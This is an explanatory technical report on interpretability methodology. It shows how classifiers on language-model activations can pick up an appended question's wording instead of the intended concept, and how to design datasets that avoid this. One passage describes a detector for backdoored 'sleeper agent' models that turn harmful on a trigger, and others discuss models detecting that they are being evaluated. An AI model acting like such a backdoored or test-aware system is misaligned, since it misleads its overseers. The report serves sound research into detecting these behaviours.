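# When a classifier on language-model activations detects the appended question instead of the concept

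## What to know first: how the model reads a prompt and how a classifier reads the model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. In doing so, it produces many intermediate vectors, called activations, which researchers study to find out what information about the text the model holds internally. They usually train a classifier, which is a second, much smaller model that takes one activation vector and outputs a label. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count such classifiers among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

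The early studies, mostly from 2015 to 2019, looked for grammatical properties such as word classes, semantic roles and sentence length. Safety researchers now look for concepts such as honesty, or a model's awareness that someone is testing it. No single word carries such a concept, so the researcher writes a scenario, often appends a question about it, and trains the classifier on activations from the end of the prompt. When there is a question, the classifier can score very well by detecting the appended question instead of the concept.

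In a hypothetical study that illustrates the hazard, a researcher has 200 scenarios of 80 tokens each (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The main character is honest in 100 of them and dishonest in the other 100. After each scenario, the researcher adds either question A, "Is this person being honest?", or question B, "Is this person at work?". The researcher pads both questions to 12 tokens, so every 92-token prompt has the scenario at positions 1 to 80 and the question at positions 81 to 92. All the numbers in this example are either illustrative or calculated.

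### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. A transformer first replaces each token with a learned vector, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write $x_i^l$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, and this vector is what "activation" means from here on. Leaving out a rescaling step that works on each token separately, one layer computes

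$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}) + \mathrm{FFN}^l(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}),$$

where $x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}$ is the sum of the first two terms. Each layer adds something to the vector and passes the total on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: the embedding plus everything that the layers have added so far.

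FFN, the feed-forward step, applies the same function to each token's vector separately. Only Attn, the attention step, moves information from one token to another, so any information about the scenario in the vector at the final question mark got there through attention.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix and turns the result into probabilities for the next token. That vector must therefore contain all the information used for the prediction, which is a good reason for researchers to take activations from it.

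GPT-3, a 2020 model whose dimensions are public, has 96 layers and produces one vector of 12,288 numbers per token at each layer. A 92-token prompt therefore yields 92 × 96 = 8,832 vectors, or about 109 million numbers. Researchers typically choose one of these vectors to give the classifier.

### Attention and the causal mask

In the attention step the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key is a score, and it determines how much of token $j$'s value goes into the update of token $i$. With the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $H$, and with $Q=HW_Q$, $K=HW_K$ and $V=HW_V$, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the formula as

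$$\mathrm{Attn}(H)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j\le i\\ -\infty & \text{if } j>i.\end{cases}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with that length. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1. The causal mask $M$ adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, which gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero because $e^{-\infty}=0$. "Causal" refers only to order in the text, meaning that each token can receive information only from itself and the tokens before it.

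For a single token, with $s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, the same calculation reads

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Later tokens are missing from the denominator too, so they cannot even dilute the weights of the earlier ones.

Suppose the prompt "Ana lied. Honest?" splits into five tokens. The first three serve as the scenario and the last two as the appended question.

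| Token to update | Ana | lied | . | Honest | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Ana | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 2: lied | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 3: . | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4: Honest | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5: ? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose the full stop in the third row has scores of 2, 1, 0, 5 and 5 with the five tokens (these numbers are invented). Without the mask, the two question tokens would receive 96% of the weight. With the mask, the weights are 0.67, 0.24, 0.09, 0 and 0, and they would be the same if the question were different or absent.

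A layer has several attention heads, which run this calculation in parallel with their own matrices and add up their outputs. All of them use the same mask. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves that the restriction still holds when layers are stacked, so no text after the scenario can alter the scenario's activations. Encoder models such as BERT don't have this restriction, so every token can draw on the text both before and after it.

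### Stored keys and values

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change when more text is added. Software that runs language models therefore keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, called the KV cache, and for each new token computes only that token's query, key and value.

In a study with appended questions, the question's tokens (81 to 92) get information about the scenario (tokens 1 to 80) only through these stored vectors. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) points out that the vectors for a text are identical whether the model processes the text alone or with a continuation. A researcher who wants both questions after all 200 scenarios can therefore process each scenario once and run each question from the stored state, which takes 200 × 80 + 400 × 12 = 20,800 tokens instead of 400 × 92 = 36,800.

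Two prompts can share stored keys and values only up to the first token where they differ, according to *Mirage* (2026). OpenAI gives developers the same rule for its prompt cache. A question placed before the scenario can therefore change every key and value that follows.

### The classifier

The commonest classifier is logistic regression. It takes a vector $h$ from each prompt and computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

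where $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, $b$ is a single number, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the prompt belongs to class 1, say "honest". Training means choosing the $w$ and $b$ that minimise $-\sum\,[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,]$ over the labelled examples, with $y=1$ for honest scenarios and $y=0$ for dishonest ones. Above $p=0.5$ the classifier outputs "honest". More flexible classifiers exist, but Barez and colleagues advise starting with simple ones: when a flexible classifier succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the model encodes the property or the classifier worked it out from something else.

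A still simpler method needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the vectors of each class and subtracts,

$$u=\bar h_{\text{honest}}-\bar h_{\text{dishonest}},$$

and scores a new prompt by the dot product $h\cdot u$. This is the difference-of-means classifier. It disregards how widely the vectors scatter within each class, whereas logistic regression can put heavy weight on a small difference if that difference is reliable. Both respond to anything that differs between the two classes, whether or not the researcher had it in mind.

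Accuracy on the training examples is worthless as evidence here. In $d$ dimensions a flat boundary can separate any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, barring special alignments among them. With 160 training vectors of 4,096 numbers each, logistic regression can reach 100% even if the researcher assigned the labels by coin flip. The usual remedy is a test set: train on 160 scenarios, hold out 40, and count only the results on the 40. (Where a scenario appears with both questions, both prompts belong on the same side of the split.)

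A random split exposes a classifier that has memorised noise, but not one that relies on a pattern running through the whole dataset, because the test set contains the same pattern. If one class always comes with question A, it does so in the 40 held-out prompts too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for test data that differ from the training data in ways that matter for the task.

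Accuracy is the share of test prompts that the classifier labels correctly. Chance level is the accuracy a classifier with no information would get. With 20 honest and 20 dishonest test scenarios, it is 50%. If 32 of the 40 were honest, it would be 80%, because always answering "honest" would be right that often. On a small test set, a classifier can also score above chance by luck. Guessing by coin flip gets at least 25 of 40 right about 8% of the time, so an accuracy of 62.5% on this test set is weak evidence that a classifier does better than chance.

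AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking and needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen honest scenario scores higher than a randomly chosen dishonest one, with ties counting half. If three honest scenarios score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three dishonest ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, seven of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Chance is 0.5 whatever the mix of classes. A classifier can have a perfect AUROC and still have poor accuracy at a given cut-off. If every honest scenario scores above 0.8 and every dishonest one scores between 0.6 and 0.7, the AUROC is 1.0, but a cut-off of 0.5 labels every scenario honest, so accuracy is just the share of scenarios that are honest.

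### Which vector the classifier receives

The readout position is the token, or set of tokens, whose activations go to the classifier. In the example it could be token 80, where the scenario ends, or token 92, where the question ends. The researcher can also combine several tokens into one vector, which is called pooling. The usual form is the average over a set $S$ of tokens,

$$h=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}x_i^{l}.$$

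If $S$ is the scenario, $h$ contains nothing of the question, because the mask prevents the scenario's tokens from attending to the question after them. If $S$ is the whole prompt, 12 of the 92 vectors in the average, about 13%, come from the question. That share is small, but its contribution can be perfectly consistent across prompts. The choice of $S$ matters enough that we compare the options separately later.

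Researchers use the word "probe" for two different parts of this set-up. Barez et al. and Sharkey et al. use it for the classifier, while others use it for the appended text, because that text is meant to draw out a concept. A sentence like "the probe detects honesty" can therefore mean that a trained model separates two classes or that a question elicits something. In this report, the small model is always called the classifier and the text is always called the appended question, and "probe" appears only in quotations and titles.

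### What a high score establishes

High accuracy on held-out prompts shows that the label is decodable, meaning that a simple rule can recover it from the activations. Low accuracy is less informative, because the rule may have been too simple or the activations may have been read at the wrong position.

A classifier can decode information from a model's activations that the model itself doesn't use. Barez and colleagues note that a vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Sharkey and colleagues would therefore use classifiers only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter. To test such a hypothesis, a researcher has to change the activations and check whether the model's output changes.

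A high score also doesn't identify which property the classifier picked up. Barez and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to tell nouns from verbs. Because word frequency correlates with part of speech, the classifier may be separating common words from rare ones. They also describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off harmful behaviour. The detector was a difference of means at the final token, computed from contrast pairs, which are prompts that differ only in a short piece of text. Here, both prompts in a pair contained the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the detector picked out triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%.

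That may be enough for someone who only wants an alarm, but it is much weaker as evidence that the model represents its own conduct as dangerous. MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves argued that activations with and without the trigger are so far apart that many directions would separate them.

The 200 scenarios can produce a more extreme form of the same ambiguity. Suppose the researcher appends question A to all 100 honest scenarios and question B to all 100 dishonest ones, then trains the classifier on the activations at token 92, and it labels all 40 test prompts correctly. The label is decodable, but "the character is honest", "question A follows" and "the last 12 tokens include the word 'honest'" describe exactly the same 100 prompts, so no statistic computed from this dataset can show which of them the classifier detects.

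## Recognise the artefact: why two questions after the same scenario are told apart almost perfectly

A classifier can get all 40 of those test prompts right without any information about honesty. This is easiest to see if the label is the question itself instead of honesty. The researcher puts both questions after each of the 200 scenarios and trains a classifier to separate the prompts with question A from those with question B. She trains it on 160 scenarios (320 prompts) and tests it on the other 40 (80 prompts).

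Someone might run this comparison to find out whether a question about honesty changes how a model represents a character. No published study seems to have done exactly this, so the example's results are derived, and its numbers are arithmetic or invented. The closest published case is in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* by Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026). They gave three models 60 patients' descriptions of their symptoms, with and without 50 to 60 tokens of multiple-choice instructions at the end.

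The score depends on whether the classifier receives the activations of the scenario's tokens, the activation of the final token, or the average activation over all 92 tokens.

### The scenario's activations are the same under both questions

Write $x_i^l(s,q)$ for the activation of token $i$ after layer $l$ when question $q$ follows scenario $s$. The claim is that

$$x_i^l(s,A)=x_i^l(s,B)\qquad\text{for every } i\le 80 \text{ and every layer } l.$$

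The proof is by induction over the layers.

Before the first layer, $x_i^0$ is the embedding of token $i$, plus a vector for position $i$ in some models. The two prompts have the same first 80 tokens, so $x_i^0$ is identical in both at those positions.

Now suppose the activations of tokens 1 to 80 agree after layer $l-1$. For a scenario token $i$, the attention step computes $\mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1})$, since the mask excludes every later position. The inputs and weights are the same, so the outputs agree. The feed-forward step works on token $i$ alone, so its outputs agree as well. The activation after layer $l$ is the sum of the old activation and these two outputs, so it agrees too.

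Since the activations agree before layer 1, they therefore agree after layer 1, then after layer 2, and so on to the last layer. The argument does not depend on the content of the question, so it also holds if the second text is a recipe or if there is no second text.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, used the same property to build an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, starting at the first token. At each position, it tries vocabulary items one by one until the resulting activation matches the observed one. This works only because the activation at a position does not depend on later tokens.

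The proof requires the first 80 tokens to be the same, which identical text doesn't always guarantee. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, the tokeniser merges a question mark and the two line breaks after it into a single token, so the last token of the symptom description differed between the two versions of each prompt. In the two Gemma models, all 60 pairs matched. Even when the tokens match, rounding leaves small discrepancies (a median of 0.28% at the last shared token in the larger Gemma model), so a numerical check of the invariance needs a tolerance.

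The activations also stay identical past token 80 for as long as the prompts match. Questions A and B both begin "Is this person", so the activations at these three words are the same under both questions. They first differ at the next word, which is "being" in one question and "at" in the other.

### Scenario tokens: exactly 50%

Suppose the classifier receives the activation at token 80, the average over tokens 1 to 80, or any other function of the scenario's activations. Each scenario then produces two identical vectors, one labelled A and one labelled B. A deterministic classifier must give both the same output, so it gets one right and one wrong. With 40 test scenarios, it gets exactly 40 of 80 prompts right.

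The AUROC is exactly 0.5 for a similar reason. The A prompts and the B prompts have the same list of scores, so if the classifier correctly ranks the A prompt from one scenario against the B prompt from another, it incorrectly ranks the B prompt from the first scenario against the A prompt from the second.

Training can't help. The difference-of-means vector is zero because both classes have the same mean. In logistic regression, each pair contributes $-\log p-\log(1-p)$ to the loss. This is smallest at $p=0.5$, so the optimal classifier outputs 0.5 for every training scenario. A larger dataset or a more flexible classifier would leave the result at 50%.

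### Below 50% when the pairs are split

The result changes if the two prompts of a scenario end up on different sides of the split. Take the extreme case in which the training set contains one prompt from each of the 200 scenarios and the test set contains the other. The test vectors are then the training vectors with every label reversed, so for any deterministic classifier

$$\text{test accuracy}=1-\text{training accuracy}.$$

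A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each test vector the label of the closest training vector. Here that vector is its twin, which is at distance zero and has the opposite label, so the classifier scores 0%. Logistic regression can usually fit all 200 training labels, in which case it also scores 0%. If regularisation limits its training accuracy to 70%, its test accuracy is 30%.

An ordinary random split of the 400 prompts gives a milder version of this effect. With 320 prompts in training, a test prompt's twin is in the training set with probability 320/399, or about 80%. The nearest-neighbour classifier gets every test prompt with a twin in the training set wrong and half of the others right, so its expected accuracy is about 10%.

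Neuroscientists know this effect from brain imaging. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with two conditions, A and B, in each of four runs. The measurement is 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second, whatever the condition. Each condition comes first in two of the runs, so the condition averages are equal and a t-test correctly finds no difference between them. A classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth gets every trial wrong. If A comes first in the held-out run, the training measurements are 10, 20 and 20 for A and 20, 10 and 10 for B. The classifier learns that high values mean A, but in the held-out run A is 10 and B is 20. Görgen and colleagues call this a mismatch between design and analysis.

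Leaving out one prompt at a time adds a second problem, which occurs even without twins. Removing an A prompt leaves 199 A's and 200 B's in the training set, so the wrong answer is always slightly more common in training. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested this on random data, where a fair AUROC is 0.5, and logistic regression averaged 0.23. When they held out two examples at a time, one from each of two equally large classes, the average returned to 0.50.

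Holding out both prompts of a scenario together therefore solves both problems. *Machine Learning Classification to Identify the Stage of Brain-Computer Interface Therapy*, a stroke study, kept each patient's scans from before and after treatment in the same fold for this reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, likewise kept all continuations of a question in the same fold. Ungrouped folds changed its results by at most 2 percentage points, but its continuations did not come in identical pairs with opposite labels.

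A score of 0% can be mistaken for a discovery, because reversing the classifier's outputs would give 100%. The reversed rule works only on scenarios whose other prompt was in the training set. On a new scenario, it still gets only one of the two prompts right. Some statistics hide the problem by ignoring whether a result is above or below chance. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) uses the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, which is common in research on whether models detect evaluations. On split pairs, this statistic would count an AUROC of 0 as perfect detection.

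### Final token: close to 100%

Token 92 is a question mark in both prompts. Before the first layer its two vectors are identical, and a classifier would score 50% there too. The difference comes from attention. For one attention head in the first layer, the output at token 92 is

$$\text{output}_{92}=(1-\alpha)\,c_s+\alpha\,m_q,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the attention weight that falls on the question's 12 tokens, $c_s$ is the weighted average of the scenario's value vectors, and $m_q$ is the weighted average of the question's. In this layer the question's value vectors come directly from its embeddings, so $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the same after all 200 scenarios. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 for both questions, the outputs differ by $0.4\,(m_A-m_B)$, whether the character is honest or not. In practice $\alpha$ varies a little with the scenario and the question, which adds a small multiple of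 $c_s$.

In later layers, the vectors at the question's tokens also contain information about the scenario, but the first layer's contribution stays in the running total unless a later layer cancels it. The model also has to distinguish the two questions to answer them correctly. If an honest character is on holiday, the answer to question A is yes and the answer to question B is no, so the vector at token 92 has to contain whatever the model uses to choose between yes and no.

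According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one reason for using the final token is that it summarises the whole prompt, which includes the question.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely have different activations at the last token. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. But their theorem doesn't guarantee a high test score. A model that assigned every prompt its own random vector would satisfy it, and a classifier would still score about 50% on new scenarios. A high score requires the difference between A and B to point in roughly the same direction for every scenario. The score near 100% at the final token is therefore a prediction about how trained models behave, not a mathematical result like the 50% at the scenario tokens.

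Evidence from the triage study fits the prediction. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a tool that turns an activation into a short text description, and had two language models judge what each description was about. At the last token of the symptom text, the judges rated all 60 descriptions as mainly medical. At the end of the multiple-choice instructions, they rated all 60 as mainly about the multiple-choice format, with the medical content secondary.

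### Average over the whole prompt: a small but constant shift

Let $S_s$ be the average activation over the scenario's 80 tokens and $Q_{s,q}$ the average over the question's 12. The average over the whole prompt is

$$h(s,q)=\frac{80\,S_s+12\,Q_{s,q}}{92}.$$

$S_s$ is the same under both questions, so it disappears when one prompt of a pair is subtracted from the other:

$$h(s,A)-h(s,B)=\frac{12}{92}\,\bigl(Q_{s,A}-Q_{s,B}\bigr)\approx 0.13\,\bigl(Q_{s,A}-Q_{s,B}\bigr).$$

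The question tokens attend to the scenario, so this difference isn't perfectly constant. Fraile Navarro and colleagues measured how constant it is for their multiple-choice instructions, in the smaller Gemma model. They compared the shift in each of the 60 cases with the average shift, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean cosine was 0.887 and the lowest was 0.758. The average shift was less than 2% as long as a typical activation in that layer. (Their instructions are four or five times as long as the questions in the example, and they compared a long prompt with a short one, so the values need not carry over.)

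Whether a classifier can use a small shift depends on how much the scenarios vary in the same direction. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the class means are $\delta$ apart, the best cut-off gives an accuracy of $\Phi(\delta/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the question averages differ by 10 units in one direction, so that the prompt averages differ by 1.3. If the scenarios have a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, accuracy is 74%. In another direction, the shift might be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.1, which gives an accuracy of 99%.

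Difference of means uses the direction in which the average activations for the two questions differ most, even if the scenarios also vary widely along it. Logistic regression can instead use a direction in which the questions differ and the scenarios hardly vary, and with thousands of dimensions it is likely to find one. A longer scenario offers little protection. With 800 tokens, the question's share of the average falls from 13% to 1.5%, but the variation between scenarios may shrink too, and accuracy depends only on the size of the question's effect relative to that variation.

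### What changes when the questions differ in length

If the researcher had left question B at 8 tokens instead of padding it to 12, the scenario's activations would still be identical, and a classifier that receives only those would still score 50%. A classifier that receives the final token's activations could use position as well as wording, because the question mark would be at position 92 in question A's prompts and 88 in question B's.

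In the whole-prompt average, the scenario no longer cancels:

$$h(s,A)-h(s,B)=\left(\frac{80}{92}-\frac{80}{88}\right)S_s+\frac{12}{92}\,Q_{s,A}-\frac{8}{88}\,Q_{s,B}.$$

The first bracket is about −0.04. Even this small value can matter, because activations of different scenarios usually have a large part in common. If this common part has a magnitude of 50 units, the difference in length alone shifts the average by 2 units, more than the 1.3 units from the wording.

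This term puts the scenario's own activations into the difference between the two averages. The question has changed only their weight in the average, but it can look as if the question had altered the activations themselves. Fraile Navarro and colleagues guarded against this misreading by repeating their comparison with an average over only the shared tokens.

Prompt length can also predict a label unrelated to the question. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the number of tokens in a programming task predicted above chance whether the model would solve it. A classifier on the activations could have relied on length without detecting anything about the model's grasp of the task. The problem is worse in the example, because counting tokens would identify the question every time.

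### Why new scenarios don't expose the problem

The study uses only two questions, and the classifier was trained on both, so only the scenarios in the test set, 40 in all, are new to it. Testing on another 10,000 scenarios would give a more precise estimate of its accuracy on these two questions, but would not show how accurate it is on a third question.

Noël's experiment shows how little the scenarios can matter. Noël took a fixed set of tasks, put text before them that presented them either as a test or as ordinary use, and computed the difference between the mean activations for the two versions. Each version had six wordings, which gave 36 combinations. For a given combination, a single task gave almost the same direction as the full set, with a cosine of 0.9925. Directions from different combinations had an average cosine of only 0.37, although all of them were meant to capture the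 same concept. The added text came before the task, so the mask didn't protect the task's activations, but the experiment still shows that adding tasks doesn't make up for having too few wordings. Noël estimates that with one wording and unlimited tasks, the reliability of a comparison between models would reach 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. With unlimited wordings it would reach 0.541.

Testing a classifier on reworded prompts reveals a reliance on wording that testing it on new scenarios misses. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), classifiers for causal direction scored at least 95% on held-out items when the training and test prompts used the same template. On other templates, without retraining, their accuracy averaged 67% and was near chance for some template combinations.

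Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found an even clearer failure. She trained classifiers on last-token activations, and they distinguished benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests almost perfectly. She then had a language model rewrite the chat requests in the format of a benchmark, and 94.5% of the rewritten requests were classified as evaluations. Testing on more questions and requests from the same sources would not have revealed this, because format would still have matched the label.

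### What the causal mask rules out, and what it doesn't

Because of the causal mask, activations at the scenario's tokens don't depend on the question that follows. The high score therefore can't come from the question changing how the model represented the scenario at those tokens.

The mask doesn't cause the confound, however. The confound exists because the label and the string are the same thing, and it would arise in a bidirectional model such as BERT as well. There it would even spread, since scenario tokens can attend to the question. The term $S_s$ would become $S_{s,q}$, and the difference between the two averages would be

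$$h(s,A)-h(s,B)=\frac{80}{92}\,\bigl(S_{s,A}-S_{s,B}\bigr)+\frac{12}{92}\,\bigl(Q_{s,A}-Q_{s,B}\bigr).$$

The expected scores, with both prompts of a scenario on the same side of the split, are these:

| Activations that the classifier receives | Causal model | Bidirectional model |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario, tokens 1 to 80 | exactly 50% | can approach 100% |
| Final token, 92 | close to 100% | close to 100% |
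| Average of all 92 tokens | usually close to 100% | usually close to 100% |

In a bidirectional model, the scenario's activations would change with the question, but that would not show that the model had reassessed the character. The scenario tokens' activations might only encode that the word "honest" appears later in the prompt, and a classifier could detect that just as easily as a reassessment.

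The causal mask still allows a model to use the scenario differently under the two questions. At the question's tokens, question A may lead the model to retrieve what the character said, and question B to retrieve where the character was. That would be a real effect of the question on how the model processes the scenario. But a classifier can separate A from B using only the words of the question, so a high score is no evidence that this effect occurs.

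### The wrong conclusion and the right one

The classifier's accuracy is 50% at the scenario tokens and nearly 100% at the final token, which could be misread as evidence that the question about honesty changed how the model represents the character. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a similar hypothesis for their triage cases, that the appended instructions change how the model represents the patient's case. They contrast it with the hypothesis that the instructions affect only how the model turns its representation into an answer.

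As part of their evidence, Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that a classifier detected emergencies from the symptom text almost equally well with and without the instructions. The AUROC was at least 0.95 in every model, and the two versions never differed by more than 0.009. The causal mask guarantees that the scores will be nearly equal, so this result can't support either hypothesis. The researchers acknowledge that masking accounts for some of the similarity, and they rely more on what they found at the last token before the answer.

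Questions A and B differ in topic, in wording and in the answers they make likely. Any of these differences could produce the shift, because every difference between the questions correlates perfectly with the label. Saying that the classifier has found the model's representation of honesty, or of a question about honesty, is therefore a weaker version of the mistake.

The data support only the claim that, at this layer of this model, the activation at the final token reliably differs depending on which of these two strings follows the scenario. In the researcher's original dataset, each class had its own question, so this difference is enough for a classifier to score nearly 100% on "honesty".

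## Decide what the label depends on, and cross it with the wording

The original dataset was flawed because every example with an honest character had both label 1 and question A. To fix it, the researcher has to decide what the label should depend on, then vary the question's wording independently of the label.

### Four sources of a label

A label can depend on the question alone, as it did when the classifier had to separate A from B. A high score then shows only that the activation differs between two strings. With dozens of wordings for each question, some of them reserved for the test set, a high score could show more broadly that the activation differs between questions about honesty and questions about work, but that would still be a claim about the questions.

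If the label depends on the scenario, an honest character is labeled honest whichever question follows. A high score is then evidence that the activation contains information about honesty, or about something that accompanies honesty in these 200 stories, such as friendlier vocabulary.

The label can also depend on both the scenario and the question, as when it is the correct answer to the question. Neither the scenario nor the question alone determines whether "yes" is correct, so a classifier that predicts the label accurately can show that the model has combined the two by the readout position.

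Finally, the label can be something the model does later, such as answering "yes". Suppose that after question A the model answers "yes" for 90 of 100 honest characters and 20 of 100 dishonest ones (invented numbers). The model's answer and the character's honesty disagree on 10 + 20 = 30 of the 200 prompts, and only those 30 can distinguish a classifier for honesty from a classifier for the coming answer. A high score is evidence that the classifier predicts behaviour, but it may do so using only the difficulty of the question.

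### Splitting an activation into parts

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation into an overall mean, an effect of the token's position, an effect of the text and a remainder. They compare this to two-way analysis of variance, a standard statistical method for measurements that depend on two factors. The same split works with scenarios and questions as the factors:

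$$h(s,q)=\mu+e_s+f_q+g_{s,q}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all prompts, $e_s$ is the mean for scenario $s$ minus $\mu$, and $f_q$ is the mean for question $q$ minus $\mu$. The interaction $g_{s,q}$ is the remainder. The split requires no assumptions about the model, but every question must follow every scenario. At the scenario's tokens, the causal mask makes $f_q$ and $g_{s,q}$ zero. At token 92, all four parts can be nonzero.

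With two questions, the mean activation under A minus the mean under B is $f_A-f_B$, because the interaction $g_{s,q}$ averages to zero over the scenarios. A difference-of-means classifier for the question therefore uses only the question's average effect. But the claim that a question about honesty makes the model process the scenario differently is about $g_{s,q}$, since it means that the question's effect depends on the scenario.

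The original dataset is no better. Write $e_H$ and $g_{H,A}$ for averages over the 100 honest scenarios, and use $D$ for the dishonest ones. Because the effects average to zero over each factor, $e_D=-e_H$, $f_B=-f_A$ and $g_{D,B}=g_{H,A}$. The researcher compared honest scenarios under A with dishonest ones under B:

$$\bar h(H,A)-\bar h(D,B)=2e_H+2f_A.$$

This adds the effect of honesty to the effect of the question and cancels the interaction. Suppose the four average activations have these invented values along one direction:

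| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9 | 3 |
| Dishonest | 7 | 3 |

The original dataset contains only the 9 in the top left and the 3 in the bottom right, a difference of 6. With all four values, she can see that the question accounts for 5 of those 6 units (an average of 8 under A and 3 under B) and honesty for 1 (an average of 6 against 5).

### The double difference

To estimate the interaction, she takes the effect of switching questions for honest scenarios and subtracts the same effect for dishonest ones:

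$$\Delta=\bigl[\bar h(H,A)-\bar h(H,B)\bigr]-\bigl[\bar h(D,A)-\bar h(D,B)\bigr]=4\,g_{H,A}.$$

In the table this is (9 − 3) − (7 − 3) = 2. Anything that depends only on the scenario or only on the question cancels.

In real data $\Delta$ has thousands of components and is never exactly zero, so she needs to know how long it would be by chance. She can shuffle the honest and dishonest tags among the 200 scenarios, keeping each scenario's two prompts together, then recompute $\Delta$, and repeat this a thousand times. If the original $\Delta$ is longer than nearly all the shuffled ones, the question's effect depends on the scenario's group.

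That still doesn't connect it to honesty. Take the first-layer attention output at token 92 again, $(1-\alpha)c_s+\alpha m_q$, and suppose that the question's share of the attention, $\alpha$, is 0.4 under question A and 0.5 under question B, whatever the scenario. The question's contribution $m_q$ then cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta=(0.6-0.5)(c_H-c_D)=0.1\,(c_H-c_D).$$

Question B leaves less attention for the scenario, which shrinks every difference between the two groups, including differences in topic or vocabulary. This alone makes the double difference non-zero. The rescaling step inside each layer can also produce interactions, because dividing a sum of two effects by its length makes each effect depend on the other.

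Models even have interactions between features with no obvious connection. In a forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks reported that classifiers could decode the exclusive-or of two unrelated features, meaning whether exactly one of them is true, from a model's activations. One feature was whether a statement contained the word "not", and another was whether the name "Alice" or "Bob" came before the statement. Knowing whether exactly one of these holds seems useless for predicting text. One commenter suggested that the two features compete for the same attention heads, so the model computes each slightly differently when the other is present. A classifier could detect that difference even if the model never used it.

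The researcher can therefore group the same scenarios by another property, such as whether they take place indoors, and compute $\Delta$ again. If the new $\Delta$ is just as large, she has no reason to attribute the first one to honesty.

### Repair with one fixed question

The simplest repair is to append question A to all 200 scenarios and keep honesty as the label. The question is now the same in both classes, so it can't help the classifier. The difference between the class averages is

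$$\bar h(H,A)-\bar h(D,A)=2e_H+2g_{H,A},$$

or 9 − 7 = 2 in the table. A high score shows that honesty, or something correlated with it in the stories, is decodable after this question.

A classifier built this way may fail after another question. Under question B the interaction changes sign, and the difference becomes $2e_H-2g_{H,A}$. A difference-of-means classifier from question A puts the class averages under B in the right order only if

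$$(e_H+g_{H,A})\cdot(e_H-g_{H,A})=|e_H|^2-|g_{H,A}|^2>0,$$

that is, only if the effect of honesty is larger than the interaction. In the table the two are equal. Under question B, honest and dishonest scenarios both average 3, and the classifier can't distinguish the averages at all.

Marks raised this worry about classifiers in general. If some feature never varies in the training data, a classifier for honesty can't separate honesty from the exclusive-or of honesty and that feature, and the two give opposite answers once the feature changes. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a reason why the damage is often limited. In the small artificial network it analyses, decoding the exclusive-or takes much larger weights than decoding a single feature, so penalizing large weights tends to make a classifier use the single feature. She can check whether the same holds in a full-sized language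 model by training the classifier under question A and testing it under question B.

### Repair with all four cells

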